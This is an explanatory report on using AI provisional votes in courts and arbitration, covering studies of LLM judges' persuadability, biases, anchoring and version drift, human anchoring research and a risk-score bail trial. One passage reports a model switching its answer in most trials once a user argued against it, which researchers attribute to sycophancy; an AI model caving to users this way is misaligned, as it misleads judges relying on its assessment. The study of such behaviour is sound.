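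Suttle and Lillis tested how much a model's verdict depends on who argues the case. They used 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing ability acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total, covering both sides of every case. Twenty model configurations acted as judges. In each trial, the judge model read a summary of the facts, the legal issue, and one argument for each party, then named a winner. The two arguments always came from different advocates.

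Because the experimenters assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate should win half the time if only the merits count. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from half. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and its opponent 25, the judge model's persuadability is

(75 − 25) / (2 × 100) = 0.25

Zero means that the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means that the same advocate always won.

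Every judge model tended to favour the stronger advocate, which won between 58% and 71% of the time averaged over all pairings, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time. Some of this is desirable, since a judge should be open to a good argument. In another test, two copies of the same advocate model argued against each other, and one had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but by small margins, so better legal content explains only part of the stronger advocates' advantage. A small trader who writes his own submissions could lose the provisional vote to a company with good lawyers in a case that a human panel would find evenly balanced.

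The order of the parties also affected who won. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between two of the advocates with the parties and their arguments swapped. The winner changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 14–17% for GPT-5.1 and in 16–18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on how much reasoning the model did. For the small model GPT-5 nano on its minimal setting, the winner changed in 58% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

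GPT-5 nano also shows why a low persuadability score can mislead. On that setting, it had the lowest average score of all 20 configurations because it couldn't identify the stronger of two arguments, not because it was hard to persuade. When it was given only an argument against its first answer, it changed its answer 82% of the time.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, changed its answer in 11% of trials when it saw only an argument for the other side. It changed in 55% when the conversation also contained its own first answer, followed by a user making the same argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. GPT-5.1 did not behave this way, but a judge who questions a chatbot about its vote and argues until it agrees with her may have learned nothing about the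 case.

### Irrelevant facts and earlier opinions

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models from 2025, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for two human biases. One is the tendency to think better of people simply because they are victims. In the test, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. People rate the student's moral character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad is broken. The models rated it 0.5 to 1.9 points higher, so most of them showed a stronger bias than people do.

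The other bias is the halo effect, in which prestige affects an unrelated judgement. Human decision-makers had made prestigious companies pay three times as much compensation as ordinary ones. Gemini also tripled the award, while four of the other models raised it but at most roughly doubled it. Whether an expert witness came from Yale or Ohio State affected the models much less than it affected people. Liu ran each version only about ten times per model, and the awards varied widely, with Gemini's ranging from $20 million to $325 million. Part of the gap between companies may also be reasonable, if the models treated the famous firm as richer and able to bear a larger penalty. In an earlier experiment with mock jurors, described in NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more consistent than people and less likely to convict, but had similar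 biases.

The order of the evidence can change an AI's vote. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, a model of December 2025, six simplified Polish criminal cases and asked them to rate the likelihood of the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, as had the Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople in the original experiment. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. Asking for an interim rating halfway through also raised GPT-4o's final rating, and it raised GPT-5.2's when the incriminating evidence came last. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its judgement increased the effect of the order by about 0.4 points.

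Models are also subject to anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some runs they told the model that the text was a revision and gave a made-up earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models graded the same texts lower in those runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell by 0.7 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three compliance categories, with human labels as the answer key. Of the 167 messages it classified correctly on its own, it switched 17 to the wrong label after seeing that label as an earlier verdict. A warning to disregard earlier verdicts prevented the overall loss of accuracy in the second experiment but didn't help with grading.

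None of these texts were legal cases, so the size of the effect in a court file is unknown. But the situation is common in court files. An appeal file, for example, contains the judgment under appeal, and a model that reads it first may partly repeat it. Similarly, if an arbitrator tells the AAA's software that she is inclined towards the owner and then receives a draft award for the owner, the draft may be repeating her own opinion.

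### Two models, one file

The most recent test, reported in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, compares 2026 models on 99 real customer complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Most were about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Panels of crowdsourced jurors had already decided them through Kleros, an online dispute service. The experimenters gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the rules and instructions that the jurors had received.

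ChatGPT found for the customer in 3 cases and Claude in 14, which was closer to the jurors' own total. The two models must therefore have disagreed on at least 11 files. The experimenters then ran the same files through the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8. It agreed with its predecessor in 88 cases. Of the 11 that changed, ten went from the customer to the company and one went the other way, which leaves

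14 − 10 + 1 = 5

wins for the customer. The company's share rose from 86% to 95%.

In one of those files, the models had the same facts but disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. A customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that he had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as strong initial evidence of fraud. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove his claim and hadn't. Neither reading is absurd, and human lawyers also differ on this point.

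Differences like this begin in training. *Caveat Lector* notes that models differ in size and learn from different collections of text, so it is unsurprising that their answers differ. Answers also vary with the instructions and the order of the material in the file. A court may not know that its model has changed. For example, an update to any of the models behind Learned Hand could shift the votes in a whole class of cases without any change in the law.

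The Lemon test has limits. The claims were small, and the human benchmark was a crowd of jurors. Three members of Kleros wrote the article, and Kleros has a commercial interest in the remedy they prefer, a panel of many models. Still, the data are public, and the comparison between the two Claude versions doesn't depend on whether the jurors were right.

### How much weight the vote deserves

An imperfect vote can still improve a decision, just as a fallible colleague's opinion can. How much it helps depends on how much weight it gets, and a simple model describes this relationship exactly.

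Suppose three arbitrators each estimate the damages, and the AI supplies a fourth estimate. Each estimate is the right amount plus an error. The errors are unbiased, so they average out to zero over many cases, and independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. Each error has a variance, or average squared error, of 1. A lower variance means a more accurate award.

Each arbitrator then moves a fraction w of the way from her own figure to the AI's, where w is the weight on advice, and the panel awards the average of the three results:

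award = (1 − w) × (average of the arbitrators' own figures) + w × (AI's figure)

Averaging three independent errors cuts their variance to 1/3. Multiplying an error by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number. So the variance of the award is

(1 − w)² / 3 + w²

| Weight on the AI (w) | From the arbitrators' errors | From the AI's error | Variance of the award |
|---|---|---|---|
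| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best weight for each arbitrator to give the AI's figure is 1/4. The arbitrators' own figures then share the remaining 3/4, so all four figures count equally. Above 1/4, the AI's figure counts for more than any arbitrator's. Averaging partly cancels the arbitrators' own errors, because some are too high and others too low, but it can't remove the AI's error, which all three share. At a weight of 1/2, the benefit of using the AI is gone. At a weight of 1, all three arbitrators simply adopt the AI's figure, and the award is three times as variable as if they had never seen it.

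A careful arbitrator who thinks the AI is about as good as she is might well give its vote a weight of one half. For a judge sitting alone, that would be correct, because her variance, (1 − w)² + w², is lowest at w = 1/2, where it is 1/2 rather than the 1 she would have without the AI. But if all three members of a panel give the AI half weight, the panel's variance is the same as if they had ignored it.

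The more accurate the AI, the more weight its vote should get. If its error has variance v, the best weight is 1 / (1 + 3v), and the vote does harm above twice that weight. A model as accurate as the three arbitrators' combined average has v = 1/3 and should get a weight of 1/2, so relying on it completely would be no worse than ignoring it. A model with v = 2 should get a weight of 1/7 and does harm above 2/7.

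Bias lowers the weight further. If the AI's figures are too high by an amount b on average, b² is added to v in the formula, so a model with v = 1 and b = 1 also deserves a weight of only 1/7. The formula doesn't account for who benefits from the errors. Random errors favour claimants in some cases and respondents in others, but a bias like the one in the Lemon files helps the same party every time, and a company with thousands of similar disputes benefits in all of them.

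The most doubtful assumption may be that the AI's errors are independent of the arbitrators'. Models learn from judges' published opinions and probably absorb some of their mistakes. If the AI's error has a correlation of 1/3 with each arbitrator's, while the arbitrators' errors remain independent of one another, the variance becomes (1 + 2w²) / 3 and the best weight is zero, because the AI mostly repeats errors the panel is already making. But arbitrators who share a professional background also share errors, and a model that didn't share theirs should get a weight above 1/4.

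The formula suits sums of money. On a yes-or-no question such as liability, the comparison is between majorities. If each arbitrator is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If all three copy an AI that is also right 70% of the time, the panel is right only 70% of the time.

Real tribunals also deliberate instead of averaging, and their members won't all give the AI the same weight. The calculation's most important assumption is that each arbitrator forms her own figure before seeing the AI's. If she hasn't, the AI's error may already have affected the figure she regards as her own, and she is giving the AI more weight than she thinks.

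The weight should also vary between parts of a vote. The tests suggest giving the AI more weight on dates, procedural steps and rule-bound questions like choice of law, and less on close appeals and cases where the judge has discretion. The arbitrator doesn't need a weight for points she can check against the file, so the formula applies only to disagreement that remains after she has checked everything she can.

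## How far are judges and arbitrators swayed by a view they see first?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how the first number people see influences their judgment, and in the past 25 years or so researchers have tested this effect on working judges. In these studies, the number or recommendation came from a lawyer, a probation officer, a court form or a pair of dice, but never from an AI.

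### Why a first number has any effect

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had students spin a wheel, rigged to stop at either a high or a low number, and then estimate what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Students who spun the high number gave much higher estimates, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes another example, in which students added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, decided whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after that year, and then estimated the actual year. Their estimates correlated with their phone numbers.

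Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they have seen, move toward an answer that seems right, and stop too soon. Similarly, people who estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 without working it out give a lower answer than people who see the same numbers in descending order, although the product is 40,320 either way. They seem to multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upward by too little. On this account, a judge who thinks the AI's 700,000 is too high works down from it and stops at the first sum she can accept.

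Another explanation is selective recall. To decide whether a number could be right, people look for evidence that fits it, and that evidence is still on their minds when they make their own estimate. In one experiment, researchers asked students whether the average textbook in the campus shop cost more or less than $7,163.52. These students then gave higher estimates than students who had not considered that price, perhaps because they had just been thinking of the most expensive textbooks they knew. Similarly, a judge who considers whether the factory owner could have lost 700,000 may think first of his largest lost order.

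Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed a third explanation, that the first number distorts the scale. They found that people gave a lower weight for a giraffe if they had just estimated the weight of a raccoon. But estimating the raccoon's weight didn't change their estimates of the giraffe's height, or of how many grand pianos would balance it. They pictured the same giraffe but had a different sense of what counts as a lot of pounds. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, researchers who study judges compare this to how an adult looks small beside an elephant and large beside a cat.

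Which of these explanations is right matters for a provisional vote. If anchoring only distorts the scale, it can skew damages and sentences but not the judge's view of the facts. If it works through recall, the AI's proposal could also affect which emails she remembers when she decides whether the supplier is liable. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), found that the evidence favours neither selective recall nor scale distortion, and suggest that each may explain some cases. Insufficient adjustment has lost support, and a more recent paper, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor.

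### Experiments on judges

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). To test anchoring, they gave the judges a case in which a delivery truck had badly injured the plaintiff and the defendant admitted liability, so the judges only had to set the damages. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The motion was frivolous, and nearly all of them denied it. Yet this group awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from the judges who never saw the motion.

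Rachlinski and colleagues report that the same team later tried other figures. Administrative law judges read about a woman whose supervisor had fired her after she complained of his racial abuse. She mentioned a "court TV show" in which a similar plaintiff had won damages, and half of the judges also learned the amount, $415,300. Newly elected judges in New York set damages for a man with lasting headaches and a stiff neck, and half of them learned that the law capped the award at $750,000. In Ohio, 105 judges assessed the case of a teacher who had lost his right arm. Some read that he had mentioned a television award of either $150,000 or $10 million, and that they had already ruled the remark irrelevant.

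In the table, the last column applies the formula for weight on advice to whole groups. The award from judges who saw no figure stands in for each judge's first estimate. For the magistrate judges, in thousands of dollars, that gives

(882 − 1,249) / (75 − 1,249) ≈ 0.31

| Judges | Figure they saw | Typical award without it | Typical award with it | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US magistrate judges | $75,000 | $1,249,000 | $882,000 | 0.31 |
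| Administrative law judges | $415,300 | $6,250 | $50,000 | 0.11 |
| New judges, New York | $750,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | 0.23 |
| Judges, Ohio | $150,000 | $750,000 | $500,000 | 0.42 |
| Judges, Ohio | $10,000,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.03 |

The awards are averages for the magistrate judges and medians for the others. A low weight can still mean a large effect. The administrative law judges moved only about a tenth of the way toward the television award, but that made their median award eight times as large. In Ohio, the $10 million figure raised the median by a third, but the awards overlapped so much that a test on the whole distribution showed no reliable difference.

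Judges had trouble ignoring numbers even when the law told them to. In another experiment, researchers told judges what the plaintiff had demanded in settlement talks and reminded them that the rules of evidence forbade them to use it. A demand of $175,000 lowered their awards and a demand of $10 million raised them. Researchers also asked bankruptcy judges to set a new interest rate for a trucker's loan, reminding them that the original rate was irrelevant according to the Supreme Court. Judges who knew that the original rate was 21% still set a higher rate than judges who didn't.

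These results don't prove that the judges were irrational. A plaintiff who would settle for $175,000 may know something about the weakness of his case, and a lender who charged 21% probably thought the trucker was a bad risk. Rachlinski and colleagues accept that nearly all of the earlier anchors could have carried some information. They make an exception for an experiment by the German psychologists Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006). Legal professionals read about a robbery, rolled two dice, said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than the total, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled higher totals tended to choose longer sentences. But the paper's three experiments were small, with at most 52 participants each, and rolling dice to sentence a robber is so strange that the participants may not have taken the exercise seriously.

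A more natural test is to change the order of a judge's cases. Rachlinski and colleagues gave about 70 new US military judges two unrelated defendants to sentence, one who had threatened a colleague with an unloaded pistol and one who had killed a man. Judges who sentenced the threat first gave it 1.15 years on average, while those who sentenced it after the killing gave it 1.61. The killing received 8.52 years when it came first and 6.65 when it came second. In Arizona and the Netherlands, judges who had just sentenced a killer were again harsher on a minor assault, but sentencing the assault first had no reliable effect on the sentence for the killing. The researchers don't know why, though they suggest that judges may feel freer to raise a short sentence than to cut a long one.

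The unit of time in which judges give a sentence can also affect its length. At a conference in Denver, 71 judges gave a man's sentence for manslaughter in years and 60 gave it in months. The first group's sentences averaged 9.7 years and the second group's averaged 66.4 months, or about 5.5 years. The researchers expect judges to get used to whatever unit their own courts use, so the gap may shrink with practice. But the designer of a provisional vote has to choose a unit, and that choice could influence sentences unintentionally.

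### How large and how reliable is the effect?

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. They measured effects in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual answers spread around the average. Seeing an anchor moved decisions by 0.58 standard deviations compared with seeing none. The gap between groups that saw a high anchor and groups that saw a low one was 0.91 standard deviations. If judges' sentences for some crime have a standard deviation of two years, an effect of 0.58 is about 14 months.

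Those averages are probably too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a striking result than a null one. Weak results from small studies are missing, which suggests that this happened here. The team used a standard method to estimate how many were missing and add them back. This added 14 results to each set and lowered the two effects to 0.40 and 0.62. In the example, 14 months becomes a little under 10. The correction is rough, because such methods work poorly when the real effect varies between studies, as it does here.

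About three-quarters of the participants in the pooled studies were laypeople. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making* reports that most research on judicial decisions has also used laypeople, as mock jurors. Legal professionals were slightly less susceptible to anchoring than laypeople (0.49 against 0.64 in the comparisons with no anchor), but the difference could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear whether a court could identify the resistant judges and give the AI only to them. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* argues that researchers can't yet measure a person's susceptibility reliably.

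Anchoring has held up better than most famous findings in psychology, many of which have been hard to reproduce. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results from all fields and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which stayed large after a correction for extensive publication bias. The evidence is weaker for numbers that people just happen to see. In one early study, the number on a football player's shirt affected predictions of how he would play, but this incidental kind of anchoring shrinks or vanishes in the larger analysis. The evidence is also weaker for prices. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods and noted that later studies found weaker and less consistent effects than early ones.

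Neither result gives much support to critics or supporters of a provisional vote. A judge's task is to consider whether the AI's figure is right, so she doesn't just happen to see it. But the doubts about prices are relevant to damages, because both require people to put a sum of money on something with no obvious price. The experiments on judges also vary a good deal. In an experiment with 112 Canadian judges, Rachlinski and colleagues reminded 64 of them of a legal cap on damages. Those judges awarded a median of $85,000, compared with $57,500 from the other 48. Almost all of that difference came from the version in which the defendant mentioned the cap, where the award was $45,000 without the reminder and $100,000 with it. In the version where the plaintiff mentioned it, the award was already $87,500 without the reminder. Each of these groups had between 14 and 26 judges, so some of the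 variation is probably noise. Bystranowski and colleagues call for researchers to repeat the original studies.

### Arbitrators

There is less evidence on arbitrators, and it is mixed. Susan Franck and colleagues (2017) tested experienced international arbitrators on investment disputes, and Bystranowski and colleagues include the results in their analysis. In one experiment, with 98 arbitrators, the gap between those who saw a high figure and those who saw a low one was 1.75 standard deviations, among the largest effects in that analysis. In a second experiment, the gaps in two such comparisons were 0.03 and 0.36 standard deviations. Arbitrators in the second experiment who saw a figure differed from those who saw none by less than 0.2 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero with about 100 people.

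So an anchor can sway arbitrators a lot in one problem and barely at all in another. This may be because experience protects them on questions for which they already have a going rate in mind, but the pooled figures can't confirm it. The results suggest that a test of the AAA's draft awards on defective roofs, for example, might not predict what happens when the AAA extends the service to employment claims.

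### Recommendations in real cases

Courts already give judges recommendations from people. Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni found that judges and probation officers agreed on the sentence in over 80% of cases, according to Rachlinski and colleagues. This agreement alone doesn't establish that the officers were in effect deciding the sentences.

Suppose that a judge and a probation officer each choose between prison and probation in 100 cases. In 70 of them the answer is so clear that both would choose it independently. In the other 30 each of them is equally likely to go either way, so they agree by chance in 15. That makes

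70 + 15 = 85

agreements, although the officer has had no influence at all.

Now suppose that only 40 cases are clear. In 30 of the other 60, the judge simply follows the officer. In the remaining 30 she decides for herself, and they agree by chance in 15. The total is again

40 + 30 + 15 = 85

but this time the officer's view settled 30 cases, and in about half of those the judge would otherwise have decided differently. An observer who sees only the 85% can't tell these two courts apart. Influence can also run the other way. An officer who has worked with a judge for ten years may recommend whatever she usually gives.

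Ebbesen and Konečni's earlier research on bail provides slightly more evidence than an agreement rate. Judges claimed to weigh the charges and the defendant's record, job and local ties. According to *Man and Machine*, they actually seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If they had weighed the other factors separately, those factors should have helped predict their decisions. But prosecutors consider the same factors before making a recommendation, so a judge who independently weighed them the same way could produce a similar pattern.

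Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton found another sign that judges simplify. They gave hypothetical cases to people who decide bail, and a rule that used only two factors best predicted the decisions of 75.5% of those people. Dhami later found much the same in observations from two British courts. If busy judges rely on one or two pieces of information, a provisional vote presented as taking account of everything else is likely to be one of them.

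The best evidence of influence in real cases comes from calculation errors on the forms that give Maryland judges a recommended sentence. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl (2012) used those errors as a natural experiment. Suppose that two burglars should both have a recommendation of two years, but an error on one man's form makes it three. The error has nothing to do with what he did, so if men in his position tend to receive longer sentences, the number on the form must be the cause. Bushway and colleagues found that the erroneous recommendations did influence sentences. Rachlinski and colleagues take the study to suggest that an anchor may raise a sentence more easily than it lowers one.

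This is probably the closest precedent for a flawed AI vote, since the judges received an official-looking recommendation and some of them acted on an error in it. It doesn't establish that anchoring was the cause, because a judge who trusts the guidelines and assumes someone has checked the form will also follow the wrong number, out of deference or because she didn't redo the sum. The cause matters to a court choosing a remedy, because a second check of the arithmetic would fix the Maryland problem but wouldn't help a judge who is still influenced by a number she knows is wrong.

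Other evidence from real cases is mixed. A study of Taiwanese judges who set compensation for the unlawful use of land found that they relied heavily on the sums the litigants suggested. Shari Diamond and colleagues analysed recordings of real American juries and concluded that the danger from lawyers' figures was overstated. The jurors seemed more sceptical of a plaintiff's demand than mock jurors usually are, perhaps because they had heard a whole trial's evidence and could argue with each other.

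### Preliminary opinions with reasons

Some human recommendations, such as tentative rulings, law clerks' memos and magistrate judges' reports, resemble a provisional vote more closely because they include reasons. In arbitration, a tribunal's secretary may prepare something similar. At the EU Court of Justice, an Advocate General, who is a member of the court but not one of its judges, may publish a reasoned, non-binding opinion on how the judges should decide.

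Agreement rates for these opinions would be as hard to interpret as those for probation officers. Judges and Advocates General study the same file and case law, and the EU court publishes a single judgment with no dissents, so outsiders can't see whether the opinion changed anyone's mind. When neither party objects to a magistrate judge's report, the district judge's approval may show only that both sides found it acceptable. If a court's final ruling matches its tentative one, the judge may have been too attached to the draft for the lawyers' arguments to change it, or the draft may have been right.

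Judges may not be able to say how much a memo influenced them. Judge Dominguez Braswell describes how a clerk reads the record, frames the issues, builds a chronology and chooses the authorities. She writes that the clerk's thinking then "dissolves into the memo", and that her own first reactions dissolve into her comments and further research. She could give an overview of how she reached a ruling but could not identify every small judgment that shaped it. This is one judge's account, not a measurement. If she is right, surveying judges about whether AI drafts influence them would leave the question largely open.

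She instead sees tentative rulings as one of the few chances judges get to notice their own leanings. Whether they serve that purpose depends on who writes them. A judge who drafts her own tentative ruling can see which way she is leaning while she can still change her mind. If a research attorney or an AI drafts it, she sees someone else's leanings and may mistake them for her own. Writing it herself doesn't fully protect her either, because in the sentencing experiments judges anchored on numbers they had chosen themselves a few minutes earlier.

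### From a bare number to a reasoned vote

Most of the experiments used a bare number, while a provisional vote comes with pages of analysis, but some findings should still apply. A vote on damages or a sentence includes a figure, and telling judges that the figure is only advisory is unlikely to stop it from influencing them, since they were influenced even by figures they had a legal duty to ignore. Having to write reasons may not protect them either. Some research suggests that people who must explain a choice are less prone to anchoring, but Rachlinski and colleagues note that asking the administrative law judges in the television experiment to explain their awards made no difference.

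The effect of seeing a view first is less clear on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the supplier broke the contract. These questions have no scale to distort or figure to adjust, but selective recall could still occur. A judge who reads that the supplier is liable may search the correspondence for the email that proves it, and pay less attention to the one in which the factory owner agreed to a later delivery date. The experiments on anchoring measured sums of money, interest rates and prison terms, so they can't show how often this happens.

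Many subjects also read only a page or two about an imaginary case, with no hearing and nothing at stake. Among the studies that Bystranowski and colleagues pooled, the effect compared with no anchor was 0.55 for short written materials and 0.43 for those over 1,000 words. Real files are far longer, which may weaken the effect further. But studies that used recordings of mock trials found a larger effect, at 1.10, so realism doesn't always reduce it. Real cases also contain competing figures. In comparisons with no anchor, a second number from the other side reduced the effect from 0.63 to 0.40, but studies that compared high and low anchors showed no such reduction. In an AAA case, the file contains the parties' figures, but neither party can respond to the AI's.

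The most important difference is that the AI's figure may be a good one. The right weight for a dice roll is zero, so any movement toward it is a mistake. But if an AI is as accurate as a judge sitting alone, and its errors are independent of hers, she should move halfway toward its figure. If she moved 0.42 of the way, as the Ohio judges did toward the $150,000 television award, she would be giving the AI slightly too little weight. The weights in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how much a provisional vote would mislead judges.

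Whether judges can tell a good figure from a bad one matters more, and the older research on this is discouraging. In the pooled studies, legally relevant anchors had an effect of 0.59 and irrelevant ones 0.52, a difference that could be chance. There were only 12 results of each kind, but if judges treat AI votes the same way, they will rely too little on the good ones and too much on the bad ones. Giving reasons with the vote might help, because a judge can find a mistake in an argument but not in a bare number, though reasons might also make a bad vote more convincing.

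Judges would also see far more AI votes than they have seen in any experiment. If one sentence can influence the next, as it did for the military judges, then reading the software's figures every day may gradually change a judge's sense of the right award for a broken arm or the right sentence for a burglary. She would then bring that sense to cases in which she doesn't use the software.

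## What did judges do when computers gave them risk scores?

Risk assessment tools score a defendant's chance of missing court or committing another crime. Virginia began giving judges sentencing recommendations based on a statistical risk score in 2003, and many American courts now use similar tools to help decide whom to release before trial. Most of the evidence on how working judges respond to a machine's advice in decisions about a defendant's freedom comes from the use of these tools.

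### What the tools compute

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures, is one of the best-known risk scores. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey use it statewide. Judges see it at the first hearing after an arrest, when they decide whether to release the defendant until the case is over, and on what terms.

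The tool assigns points to facts such as the defendant's age, current charge, earlier convictions and missed court dates, then adds them up. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. It does not use race or gender.

A second set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation, taking account of state law, local resources and how much risk the county is willing to accept. The recommendation is partly a prediction and partly a policy, so two counties could give the same man the same scores but opposite recommendations without either making a mistake.

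Most of these tools rely on old and fairly simple statistics. *Man and Machine* found only one real-world use of more advanced machine learning for this purpose, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The tools are only moderately accurate. If one defendant got into trouble after release and another did not, a tool that guessed at random would score the first as riskier half the time. The six pretrial tools in one review did so 64% to 73% of the time.

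### The Dane County trial

In 2017 Dane County, Wisconsin, began a randomised trial of the PSA. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* as the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases.

The trial randomised cases rather than judges. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the events that led to the arrest. Sometimes the defence lawyer also described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal record.

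The judge then chose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant had to pay before going home. The judge could add other conditions, such as monitoring, but the researchers left those out of their analysis.

The main published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year of the trial, counting only each defendant's first case. The judge had the printout in 948 of them and not in the other 943. Raji and Liu (2025) report in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part, so another judge might have reacted quite differently.

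Staff calculated the tool's recommendation in every case, including those in which the judge never saw it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, could therefore measure how often the judge would have agreed with the tool anyway. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) when the judge had not seen it, and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) when the judge had.

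*Man and Machine* reports that judges with the printout followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but 70% is the rate of agreement with recommendations the judge had not seen. The influence of the printout is the difference between the two rates, 5.6 percentage points. Since the judge disagreed with the unseen recommendation in 30.1% of cases, the printout removed

5.6 / 30.1 ≈ 0.19

or a little under a fifth of the disagreements. For a choice between two options, this is the nearest equivalent to a weight on advice. It is a rough figure, and the margin of error allows anything from about 6% to 32%.

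The same counts also show which way the judge moved.

| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge became harsher when the tool recommended cash bail and more lenient when it recommended a signature bond. These shifts almost cancelled out, so the bottom row shows that the judge imposed cash bail about equally often with and without the tool. This is why Imai and colleagues could report little overall effect on the judge's decisions even though the tool influenced some of them.

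### Did the decisions improve?

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. The judge may give a signature bond to someone who then gets into trouble, or impose cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Researchers can observe only the first, since nobody knows what a defendant who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

Randomisation solves this problem because the two groups of cases should contain the same share of defendants who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Each of these defendants either gets a signature bond, in which case the researchers can count him, or gets cash bail needlessly. If the share who get a signature bond and commit no new crime is one percentage point higher in one group, the share who get cash bail needlessly must be one point lower in that group.

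The preliminary counts for new crimes that Imai and colleagues published work out as follows.

| Result | Without the printout | With the printout | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 of 943 (22.38%) | 202 of 948 (21.31%) | −1.07 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 of 943 (52.39%) | 503 of 948 (53.06%) | +0.67 |

The first kind of error fell by 1.07 points. The second must have fallen by 0.67 points, so the total error rate fell by

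1.07 + 0.67 = 1.74 points

This difference is too small to distinguish from chance, because a rough calculation from the same counts gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more refined method, and also found no significant change in errors, whether they looked at new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. The trial makes a large improvement unlikely, but the tool could still have helped or harmed a little.

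Imai and colleagues also saw signs that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with riskier men. Only 400 of the defendants were women, and the researchers treat this finding as suggestive.

### Would the tool have done better alone?

No group in the trial left the decision to the tool, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work out what would have happened if one had. When the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge imposed cash bail, no one could see how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had, given the trial's data.

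Even in the best case, the tool alone would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. In the cases without a printout, the tool recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge imposed it 25% of the time. The tool and the judge generally did not differ significantly in how often they would have released someone who then got into trouble.

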